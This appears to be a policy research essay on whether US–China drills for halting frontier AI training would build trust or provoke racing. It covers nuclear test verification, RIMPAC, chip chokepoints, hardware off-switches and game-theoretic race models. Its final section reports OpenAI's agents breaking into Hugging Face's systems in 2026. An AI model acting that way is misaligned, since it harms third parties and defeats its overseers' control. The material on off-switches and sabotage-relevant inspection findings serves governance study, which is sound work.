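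The United States and the Soviet Union each sent scientists, technicians and observers to the other's test, and they discussed the results together, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Strategic Study India's *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014), which collects participants' memories, reports that both sides said they were satisfied. On the morning of the Nevada test, a federal official asked who all the people crowding the control bunker were. They came from eighteen organisations.

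Both governments risked giving away secrets. A cable so close to a bomb may pick up electrical signals that give clues about how the weapon works, and visitors see how the host prepares its tests. Photographs accompanying the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* show American and Soviet specialists at Semipalatinsk beside the test container before it went into the shaft.

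The hosts protected themselves by choosing the explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*, the Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measurements. The Americans therefore didn't need to expose their most sensitive work. The Soviets accepted a great deal of intrusion. They let American military transports fly across thousands of miles of Soviet territory, and let the Americans drill a hole with an American rig to American standards.

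### From the experiment to the 1990 protocol

The treaty's new verification protocol, signed by the first President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev in June 1990, kept both methods. For a test expected to exceed 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site and record the tremors at seismic stations inside the host country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The protocol also let the host attach devices to the visitors' cables to block signals that might reveal the weapon's design. Both governments had gained practical experience of the cables, the drilling and the visitors from the experiment before they wrote these rules.

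The treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the American teams never measured another Soviet explosion.

AI experts could hold a similar experiment before anyone attempted a halt drill. Suppose each country carried out a training run of known size on 1,000 H100 chips, working at half speed for a day. That would take about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, within the range that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor. Visitors would estimate the total first from the electricity supply and then from records of the chips' work. If they could infer from the electricity only that the chips had run at between 30% and 50% of full speed, their estimate would range from 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. Comparing both estimates with the true figure would show how far to trust each method. The host could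 train a model of no commercial value, much as the Americans in Nevada could explode a bomb chosen for the experiment.

The experiment is weaker evidence about stopping. Neither country halted its nuclear tests for it, and both had accepted the 150-kiloton limit fourteen years earlier. The United States and China have no agreed limit on training runs to verify. A bomb also goes off at a known place and time, whereas a secret training run could be happening in a building visitors don't know about.

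### China at RIMPAC

RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific) is the world's largest international naval exercise and normally takes place every two years. China first took part in 2014, with four ships. Business Insider's *China Deploys Spy Ship Off The Coast Of Hawaii* reports that American law kept Chinese sailors out of drills that would reveal military secrets. Both governments still hoped that contact between the navies would ease tension and make dangerous misunderstandings less likely.

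China also sent a fifth ship without an invitation. Erickson and de La Bruyere (2014), in *China's RIMPAC Maritime-Surveillance Gambit*, identify it as one of the Chinese navy's three most advanced spy ships, built to collect electronic signals from nearby vessels and aircraft. It stayed outside American territorial waters. Pacific Sentinel's *China Says Spy Ship Operations at RIMPAC 'In Line With International Law'* (2014) reports that China's defence ministry defended its activities as lawful. The United States could not easily object, since its own ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence off China's coast.

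*China Sends Spy Ship to RIMPAC Exercise* (The Maritime Executive, 2014) reports that the American navy played down the risk and noted that a similar Chinese ship had come in 2012. China evidently saw no contradiction between attending an exercise and spying on it. Its invitation covered only the less sensitive drills, so it could still learn something by watching from outside.

China returned in 2016. On 23 May 2018, the Pentagon (2018) withdrew China's invitation to that year's exercise as an "initial response" to its militarisation of disputed islands and reefs in the South China Sea. American officials said they had strong evidence that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there. A few days earlier, China had landed bombers in the area during a training exercise.

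China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the decision "very non-constructive", the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. According to the Associated Press (2018), he said the deployments were necessary to defend Chinese territory and compared them to the American military presence in Hawaii and Guam. Another Chinese statement, in DW's *China slams US after disinvited from military drills*, said that closing the door to communication would not help the two militaries trust each other.

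That July, a Chinese surveillance ship appeared off Hawaii again. This time the exercise's maritime commander said he was very disappointed that an uninvited ship could disrupt the event. China had sent such ships before it first took part, while it was a guest and after it lost its invitation, so taking part made no visible difference to its spying. Complaints about the ships grew stronger as relations got worse.

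### Taking part and getting along

| | Proliferation Security Initiative | Joint Verification Experiment | RIMPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Weapons smugglers and the states they supply, North Korea above all | Neither side alone, since each measured the other | No named country |
| Who took part | Eleven founders and later many others; China and North Korea stayed outside | The United States and the Soviet Union, each as host and visitor | More than twenty countries in 2014; China in 2014 and 2016 |
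| What the exercise revealed | How well navies, police and customs officers could work together | Site procedures, measuring equipment and the power of two explosions | The less sensitive drills, plus whatever the Chinese spy ship recorded |
| How relations were moving | Mixed, and very bad with North Korea in 2009 | Improving quickly | Worsening by 2018 |
| What followed | North Korean threats; Chinese cooperation without endorsement | The 1990 protocol and a treaty in force | A withdrawn invitation and continued surveillance |

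The 1988 experiment owed much of its success to better relations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* calls it "a product of the thaw" under Gorbachev. By 1987, Moscow was already letting American university seismologists do related work, running earthquake-measuring equipment in the Soviet Union with Soviet colleagues in a project organised by NRDC, a private environmental group.

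But the thaw alone had not ended the quarrel over measurement. The foreign ministers were still stuck on it in September 1987, more than two years after Gorbachev took power. The decision to try both methods let them move forward without either side admitting it had been wrong. The two governments were about to sign a treaty scrapping their medium-range missiles and might have found another solution, so the experiment probably sped up agreement on measurement rather than making it possible.

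Membership did little to protect relations in the other cases. Russia joined the PSI's leading group in 2004 and seized Crimea ten years later. China kept building up its outposts in the South China Sea in the years its navy visited Hawaii. Exercises let officers meet and governments learn, but these benefits are unlikely to outweigh a territorial dispute.

None of these cases involved a hostile state taking part in an exercise aimed at stopping it. The Soviet Union took part as an equal when relations were warming, and China attended RIMPAC as a guest, in an exercise that did not rehearse action against it. The organisers of a halt drill could come closer to the conditions of 1988 by arranging one halt in each country and opening both to the other side's experts. If they instead practised blocking chips bound for China and only invited Chinese officials to observe, these precedents would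 give them little reason to expect the officials to be reassured.

The terms on which a rival attends also matter. China took part in RIMPAC by invitation, so Washington could remove it over an unrelated dispute. In 1988, each government hosted the other's experts and sent its own, so shutting the other side out would have risked its own visit. Paired drills would give China similar leverage to keep its place. If it attended only by invitation, it could be excluded in the next dispute over chips or Taiwan, and the drill would become another source of conflict between the two governments.

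## What a drill would reveal about chokepoints

Even if the United States and China hosted each other's experts on equal terms, each would learn more about how to stop the other's AI development. A halt would work through chokepoints. The companies that control them are publicly known, but a drill would also show how quickly and reliably governments can act through those companies.

### Where a halt could press

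A new AI chip depends on a handful of suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in Mint (2026) that one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Lesser-known suppliers matter too, since making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

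Once the chips exist, governments have to act where people use them. The owner of a datacentre can stop a training run, and its electricity supplier can cut power to the whole building. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can close their accounts.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What an order there would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and optics | ASML and Zeiss | The expansion of chip factories, over years |
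| Advanced chip making and packaging | Mostly TSMC | The supply of new chips, over months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The supply of new chips, over months |
| Large datacentres | Their owners and host governments | Runs already under way, probably within hours |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Everything at a site, including services to customers |
| Cloud access | Cloud companies | Developers who rent their chips, including foreign ones |

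The measures in the first three rows of the table affect only future chips, so they would be little use in an emergency or a short drill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American policy would let Chinese customers buy almost a million H200s, an older but still capable Nvidia chip. If these arrived evenly over a year, a one-day ban on shipments would delay about 2,700 of them. By comparison, training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months.

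A rehearsed one-day embargo would not slow anyone's training. It would only show whether exporters and customs officers followed instructions, so it would be hard to present as an act of restraint.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who wrote the article in Mint, are among them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* is an interview with Fithian, a statistician, and Holliday, a philosopher. Their plan would stop frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes:

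1. Factories stop making chips that can train new models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models well but restrict the operations that training needs. Some would have one approved model built into their circuits.
3. Governments find and register the existing training-capable chips, and inspectors check that nobody is training on them.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

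Fithian thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide, because a cheater would have to spend months using a fleet of chips like the one that trained Astra while pretending to use it for something else. Companies also report expensive equipment to the tax authorities, which helps governments find it. He concedes that the tools for checking old chips are still in development. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mostly on checks that chips are running only inference. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but would let some training continue.

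The Mint article also warns that governments may lack the patience to keep a pause going, that a census may miss too many old chips, and that today's leading developers could become protected monopolists.

Holliday says the paper considers only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too. But when Nautilus asked about a country that refused, Fithian replied that the country could "at least be slowed down a lot", though imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. American allies control most of the supply chain, so a Chinese official could reasonably read this as describing what would happen to China if it refused.

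The same official might also notice Fithian's remark that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A freeze on chip production would preserve that gap until owners retired their old chips. If the agreement collapsed in its second or third year, the United States would restart well ahead.

A drill could test only parts of the plan. Chips take months to make, so nobody would learn much by stopping a factory for a day. Officials could practise registering old chips and sending factories mock orders, but these are also the first steps they would take to prepare an embargo.

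### One set of controls, two uses

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn a network that many countries share into a weapon. International networks for money, information and goods tend to develop hubs, through which much of the traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can watch what its adversaries are doing or cut them off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

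To use a chokepoint against another country, a state needs a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies to compel the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, had both for the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers, so they could watch the traffic and exclude a country. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that a country be cut off.

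Farrell and Newman write, "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." When Washington left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, for example, it threatened to penalize foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

An emergency brake on AI could go the same way. Governments would need a register of chips, an authority to decide which chips and buyers an order covers, and companies to carry out the order. They would need all of these whether they wanted to stop everyone's training or just one country's, though the list of targets would be shorter for one country.

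Engineers have published designs for chips with a built-in off-switch, including one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). In a related scheme, chips need a licence signal to keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the issuer could withhold the signal from chips that reach an unauthorised country. It rates the idea as politically speculative because governments would worry about their sovereignty.

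American policy proposals often combine the two uses openly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that Washington develop ways to verify agreements with countries it distrusts. It also recommends extending the US lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The two aims can be consistent, since leverage might persuade China to negotiate, but a Chinese official would have trouble telling which aim a particular drill served.

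Political scientists in the liberal tradition would expect the danger to be smaller. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argue that global networks have several hubs, that countries usually depend on each other, and that lopsided networks even out over time. China's hold over rare earths partly supports this view, but it did not stop Washington from using its own hubs.

The organisers could make the halt mechanism safer by sharing control of it. If an order needed Beijing's signature as well as Washington's, the agreement could hardly be used to cut off China. However, the countries with the factories could still cut it off without using the agreement, and the drill would have made them better at doing so.

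### What outsiders know already

China can learn about ASML without a drill. Drafts of halt agreements and designs for off-switches are already public, as is the speed of at least one kind of order. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took the company's most powerful model offline in a day.

Some of the weaknesses are known too. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that American export controls govern chip sales but do not verify where the chips end up. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending restricted servers worth more than $300 million to China. In that case and an earlier one, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct events months or years after they happened.

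A drill would measure delays and expose obstacles that observers can now only guess at. They might learn that one ministry issued its order in four hours and another took four days, that a company's lawyers wanted a court ruling first, or that an allied government could not act without its parliament. They might also see where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the drill would test the institutions needed to carry out a halt, since the shape of the network is already public.

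The most sensitive of these findings would concern coordination among allies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment to restrict China further. A drill in which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stopped equipment deliveries at the same hour would show how well that alignment might work.

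### Whether the added knowledge matters

A rival's fear of a cut-off depends on whether it thinks the organisers want one and could manage it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it sees a 20% chance that they want to cut off its chips, and a 25% chance that they could get their allies and companies to act together. It would then put the risk of a cut-off at 5%. If a smooth drill raises the second figure to 75%, the perceived risk triples to 15%, although nobody's intentions have changed.

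To bring the risk back to 5%, the drill would also have to lower the first figure from 20% to under 7%. This would take a likelihood ratio of 3.5, close to the ratio of 4 in the earlier example of a strong drill. So a drill could be quite good evidence of peaceful intentions and still leave the rival no calmer than before. With a ratio of 1.2, the risk would still be about 13%.

The result changes if the rival already believes the worst about the organisers' ability. A government that put the second figure at 75% before the drill would learn nothing alarming from a success, and any evidence of restraint would reassure it. A clumsy drill might even calm it, but would also show that a real halt would fail.

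The same measurements could also make a halt safer for both sides. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses between two leading powers, an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Suppose a secret project would take twelve months to gain a decisive lead, and the other side would need five months to notice it and four to respond, leaving three months to spare. If a drill showed that responding would take eight months, the total would rise to thirteen and the agreement would be unsafe, but the two countries could fix it before relying on it.

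The margin can also shrink over time. The paper points out that computing power keeps growing during an honest pause, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier sooner. If growth cut the twelve months in this example to eight, the three months to spare would be gone. The hardwired pause is partly an answer to this, because it would stop the growth of computing that can train models.

Reaction times are therefore as useful to a state that expects to be embargoed as to one that intends to honour a halt. China's behaviour offers some evidence of which kind of state it thinks it is.

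### How China has responded to pressure

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes China's response as a bet on cheap electricity, domestic AI chips and open models that need less computing. By 2025, Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue had reportedly fallen from more than 20% to about 5%, according to Fudan University.

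The restrictions were not the only cause, since Beijing had set targets for making its own chips as early as 2015. Progress has been uneven. American policy would allow China about a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. In the autumn, Fithian told Nautilus that China could build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needed foreign components. China seems to be preparing for a cut-off that it could not yet withstand, so it has reason to be nervous about a drill.

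The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how little it takes to make China suspicious. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American export rules, but Washington blocked its sale in 2025 and then changed its mind, which angered American national security experts (Phenomenal World, 2025). On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged functions for tracking the chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips with location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

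The issue returned with the H200. Rules that Washington adopted in January 2026 require the chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, which heightened Chinese fears of tampering, according to Fudan University. By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but late that month Nvidia still had not delivered any. President Trump said China was holding back because it wanted to develop its own chips, while Fudan's article attributes the delay to the American conditions. Both explanations are plausible, and each side had a reason to blame the other. In November, Washington tightened its rules again, with the new permits for shipments to South-East Asia.

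In 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over what were still only proposals in Congress. If the organisers of a drill used an off-switch built into American chips, even if only on their own machines, they would show every Chinese company with similar chips the very thing Beijing had been worried about. Telephoning a company to ask it to stop its run would achieve the same halt without proving anything about the hardware.

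China has also used a chokepoint of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, Beijing announced much wider controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements, and Washington suspended its subsidiary rule for a year.

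The United States responded much as China had to chip controls, by looking for other suppliers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends using Pax Silica, an American-led framework, to secure critical minerals and an allied supply of AI chips. In late 2026, Eichengreen and colleagues still counted refined rare earths among materials that only a few countries supply.

States would probably react less strongly to a drill than they did in these episodes, because chip controls and mineral licences did economic damage for months or years, whereas a drill would last about a day. Still, each side treated pressure on a chokepoint as a reason to depend on it less. If a drill sped this up, it would weaken the means of halting AI that it was supposed to test. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out what governments would need to restrain AI later, relies on close tracking of chip production,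 and a second supply chain outside the agreement would make that much harder.

### Why monitoring can endanger the host

A drill could also reveal its organisers' own weaknesses to rivals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit weapons, although both sides would save money. The usual explanation is that states fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it, but that inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement may also learn how to attack the host.

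A workable agreement therefore needs enough monitoring that states would not benefit from cheating, but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the visitor would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. In some cases, no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. The host would gain 10 units by cheating successfully and lose 5 if caught, so it can expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. The agreement is worth 4 units to the visitor, so the visitor will break it if attacking the host would be worth more.

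| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Visitor's gain from attacking | Would the host cheat? | Would the visitor attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 0 | Yes | No |
| Visits to declared sites | 60% | 2 | Yes | No |
| Free access to all sites and records | 80% | 6 | No | Yes |

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases, which cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons left to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weakness. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which foreign spies could count without anyone's permission.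 During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise agreed mostly on weapons they could monitor from outside.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, where hawks can block a treaty. Coe and Vaynman think hawks have this power mainly because neither side will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

If the organisers of a live AI drill let visitors watch a large training run stop, the visitors would learn who can order a halt, what equipment the run depends on and how long it takes to recover. Someone planning to sabotage the run in a crisis would want to know the same things. Frontier models matter more to national power every year, so the damage a saboteur could do with this knowledge is probably growing.

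A complete stop does have one advantage over a slowdown, which is that inspectors need only confirm that a datacentre is doing no training, without examining the training itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors wide physical access to AI companies and letting them read the companies' messages, work logs and code. This might verify fairly detailed restrictions, but it would make the companies, in the article's words, "transparent to auditors from competing nations".

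### Showing less

The organisers could run a tabletop exercise with invented companies and response times. Officials would still learn who has to sign what, and a spy who stole the results would learn little about real datacentres. But the rival would learn equally little about the organisers' intentions, so the drill would be better for training officials than for reassuring the rival.

Or the organisers could hold a real drill and keep the detailed report closed, publishing only that the runs stopped and restarted on time. This would suit findings about weak detection, which would help a future cheat more than the public. But an excluded rival would have to take the published version on trust. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. If the rival took part and received the full report, closing it to everyone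 else would not protect the organisers from that rival.

Managed access is more promising. A host lets inspectors check agreed facts while covering or switching off whatever else they might see, much as the 1990 nuclear testing protocol let hosts block signals from the visitors' cables. In the table above, suppose that covering sensitive equipment cut the chance of detection from 80% to 75% and the visitor's gain from attacking from 6 to 3. The host would still have no reason to cheat and the visitor would no longer have a reason to attack, so a previously impossible agreement would become workable.

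It is uncertain whether real inspections could do this well. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, finds that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. That is encouraging for detection, but secrecy is harder to guarantee because a host can't be sure which of the facts it has agreed to show will help an attacker.

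The organisers could also limit the drill to their own training runs and leave the chip supply alone. Such a drill is closer to Jervis's fort, which can only defend, than to his artillery, which can also attack. It would do more to calm a rival than secrecy would, because the rival could see from the orders whom they covered. The organisers would still reveal how to stop their own models. Using an unimportant run on a small cluster would reveal less, but they would lose little by stopping it, and the rival would know that.

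## Whether a drill would start a race before the halt

Even a drill confined to the organisers' own training runs could lead a rival to speed up. If the drill makes a real halt seem more likely, and a halt may freeze states in their positions, a rival gains by getting further ahead, or less far behind, before the halt begins. Such preemptive racing would probably be the worst result for the organisers, because it would bring closer the systems they want to be able to stop.

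In September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, smaller companies made much the same complaint about a freeze. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones, and expects that whoever had the strongest model during a freeze would dominate the market. Bellamy has a commercial interest in saying so, but a government whose developers are six months behind could reason the same way.

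A lead could grow during a halt. A RAND report models how economic feedback can turn a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival, through gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware. Most proposed halts would leave inference running, so the leader could keep earning more from its better models and spend the money preparing for the restart. But a state that expected to fall further behind without a halt might welcome one.

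### When a crash effort pays

A state should race before an expected halt if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of a freeze, V is the value of the better position and c is the cost of a crash effort. In this invented example, V is 100 and c is 8.

| Situation | p | V | p × V | Does racing pay at c = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drill | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| After a drill | 15% | 100 | 15 | Yes |
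| After a drill, with an early baseline | 15% | 40 | 6 | No |

The baseline in the last row is a date, set before the first drill, from which the halt agreement would measure each state's position. Chips bought after that date would not add to a state's allowance, and the state would have to shelve any model trained after it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases worked roughly like this. Governments adopted it in 1997 but measured most countries' cuts from 1990, so those countries could not get a larger allowance by burning more coal in 1996. An AI baseline could not void everything a crash effort gained, because engineers would remember what they had learned and a government might hide a model. In the example it voids 60% of the gain, which is enough to deter a crash effort.

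Without a baseline, racing is the better choice for a rival once it puts the chance of a freeze, p, above 8%. One drill probably couldn't push a rival past that point in the winter of 2026–27, because Washington has not committed to stopping anything and the best-known advocate of pacing calls a pause infeasible. If Beijing puts the chance of a freeze at 1% and a drill triples it, the resulting 3% is still below the threshold. A drill held alongside serious treaty negotiations would be more dangerous, because the rival's estimate might already be close to 8%.

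The formula also leaves out time. A crash effort is wasted if the halt comes before it is finished, so there is time to race before a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, but not before an emergency stop. Much of c is also non-monetary. Leading companies already keep nearly all their chips busy, so to race harder they would have to take chips away from customers or spend less time on safety testing. A government that seriously feared losing control of AI would count the reduced testing heavily in c.

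### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a state would choose to pause. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, written by researchers mostly at KU Leuven in Belgium and at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

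In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1. Four other quantities determine the result:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's advantage
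- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, which falls on both states and can be greater than 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the better-placed state less sure to win

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds by a factor of e^B, where B = 0.15 ÷ σ. The laggard is willing to pause alongside a pausing leader only if

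C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Three similar formulas cover the leader and the case where the other state races. Together they produce four outcomes, which the paper calls worlds.

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be very costly |
| Preemption | Both race | The cost seems low compared with the prize |
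| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | The cost is moderate and the states are fairly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The cost is moderate and the gap is clear |

Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, is the outcome that should worry the organisers of a drill. It can arise in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause, but a 38% chance if it alone races. If C is 2, the better odds are worth the added danger, so the laggard races. The leader still pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. If C is 4, the danger outweighs the better odds and the laggard pauses too. With this gap, the leader pauses alone whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

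A drill would not change σ, because it would provide no evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. It might raise officials' estimates of C after they had spent a day working through an AI emergency. A drill could not lower W by itself, but the agreement behind it could, for example by promising the laggard a share of the benefits. In the example with C at 2, cutting W from 1 to 0.6 would be enough to make the laggard pause.

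Each state's expectations of the other matter most in the Trust world. Suppose the two states are level, C is 3 and the other numbers are unchanged. By the preprint's formulas, each should pause if it is at least 48% confident that the other will. The strong drill in the earlier example of costly signals raised a rival's confidence from 40% to 73%, which would turn a mutual race into a mutual pause. In the Subversion world, the laggard sprints because it is already sure that the leader will stop, so the same drill would achieve nothing.

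The effect of a drill depends a lot on how far apart the states are in AI development and how much they fear losing control of AI. China is behind, and if its leaders were only moderately afraid, they would be closer to Subversion than to Trust in the model.

But the model has no period before the halt, because each state chooses only once, and nobody enforces the pause. If inspectors would catch a lagging state that trained during a halt, that state would have to speed up its training beforehand. Roussel and colleagues accept that the result could differ if states chose repeatedly. In that case, they expect a state to pause only until the benefit of more safety work falls below the benefit of being first.

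*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does allow many moves. Its players are two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, both race. At medium risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high risk only pacing is.

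Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and by 5% a year if both kept pace with safety research. Both would then do better to keep pace if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year, the difference between the two growth rates.

In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it or for safety research. If a company that is behind sped up after a drill, that might therefore be consistent with an eventual joint pause. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a point in favour of drills with inspectors, which would shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden.

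*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that the temptation to sprint is real, since falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. In each round, they chose between a safe action, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them a step and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time, so players didn't know when it would stop. A state that is behind and expects a halt at an unknown date would be in a similar position, though it would have far more to lose.

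### Limits that people saw coming

People have sometimes acted before a limit applied to them, as the nuclear powers did in 1958. On 22 August, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. American scientists then fired 37 shots in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October, about half of them small safety experiments. They also fired three high above the South Atlantic. Britain finished a series in the Pacific. The Soviet Union, which had announced its own halt in March after completing its spring tests, resumed on 30 September and fired about twenty shots, the last two just after the moratorium was supposed to begin.

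The conditions for that rush before a halt were close to ideal. The date was public and almost certain, so p was near 100%. Many of the devices were ready or nearly ready, so c was low, and some of the tests would have happened a little later anyway. A drill would raise p only slightly and would give a rival no date. The moratorium also went ahead despite the rush, and none of the three countries tested for almost three years after those last Soviet shots.

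On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would end the moratorium and resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It fired more than fifty in the next ten weeks or so, including the largest ever built. Nobody can prepare that many tests in two days, so in this case the racing took place during the moratorium, as the Soviet Union got ready to test as soon as the halt ended. President Kennedy later complained about secret preparations and said the United States would not again accept a moratorium without inspection.

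Landowners in North Carolina acted on much weaker evidence that a limit was coming. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines, and American law restricts logging where it lives. An owner who cuts the pines while they are young never has woodpeckers, so the restrictions never apply. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied logging on more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. Owners of plots closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees and cut them at a younger age.

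These owners are a closer match for a state watching a drill. They knew woodpeckers were nearby, but not whether or when they would be affected. Their behaviour is evidence that even a modest rise in p can matter.

Forest owners who logged early to avoid woodpecker protections had unusually little to lose, though. They could still sell the timber, and once the old trees were gone, the law had nothing to protect on that plot. A state that trained a better model before a halt would still have to obey the halt. The owners also had no rival who might respond by cutting faster, and their obligations were not based on a count of the trees made before the woodpeckers arrived.

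### The company pauses of 2026

Two AI companies interrupted their own training in 2026, and their competitors could have taken advantage. The first was OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this kind of post-training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

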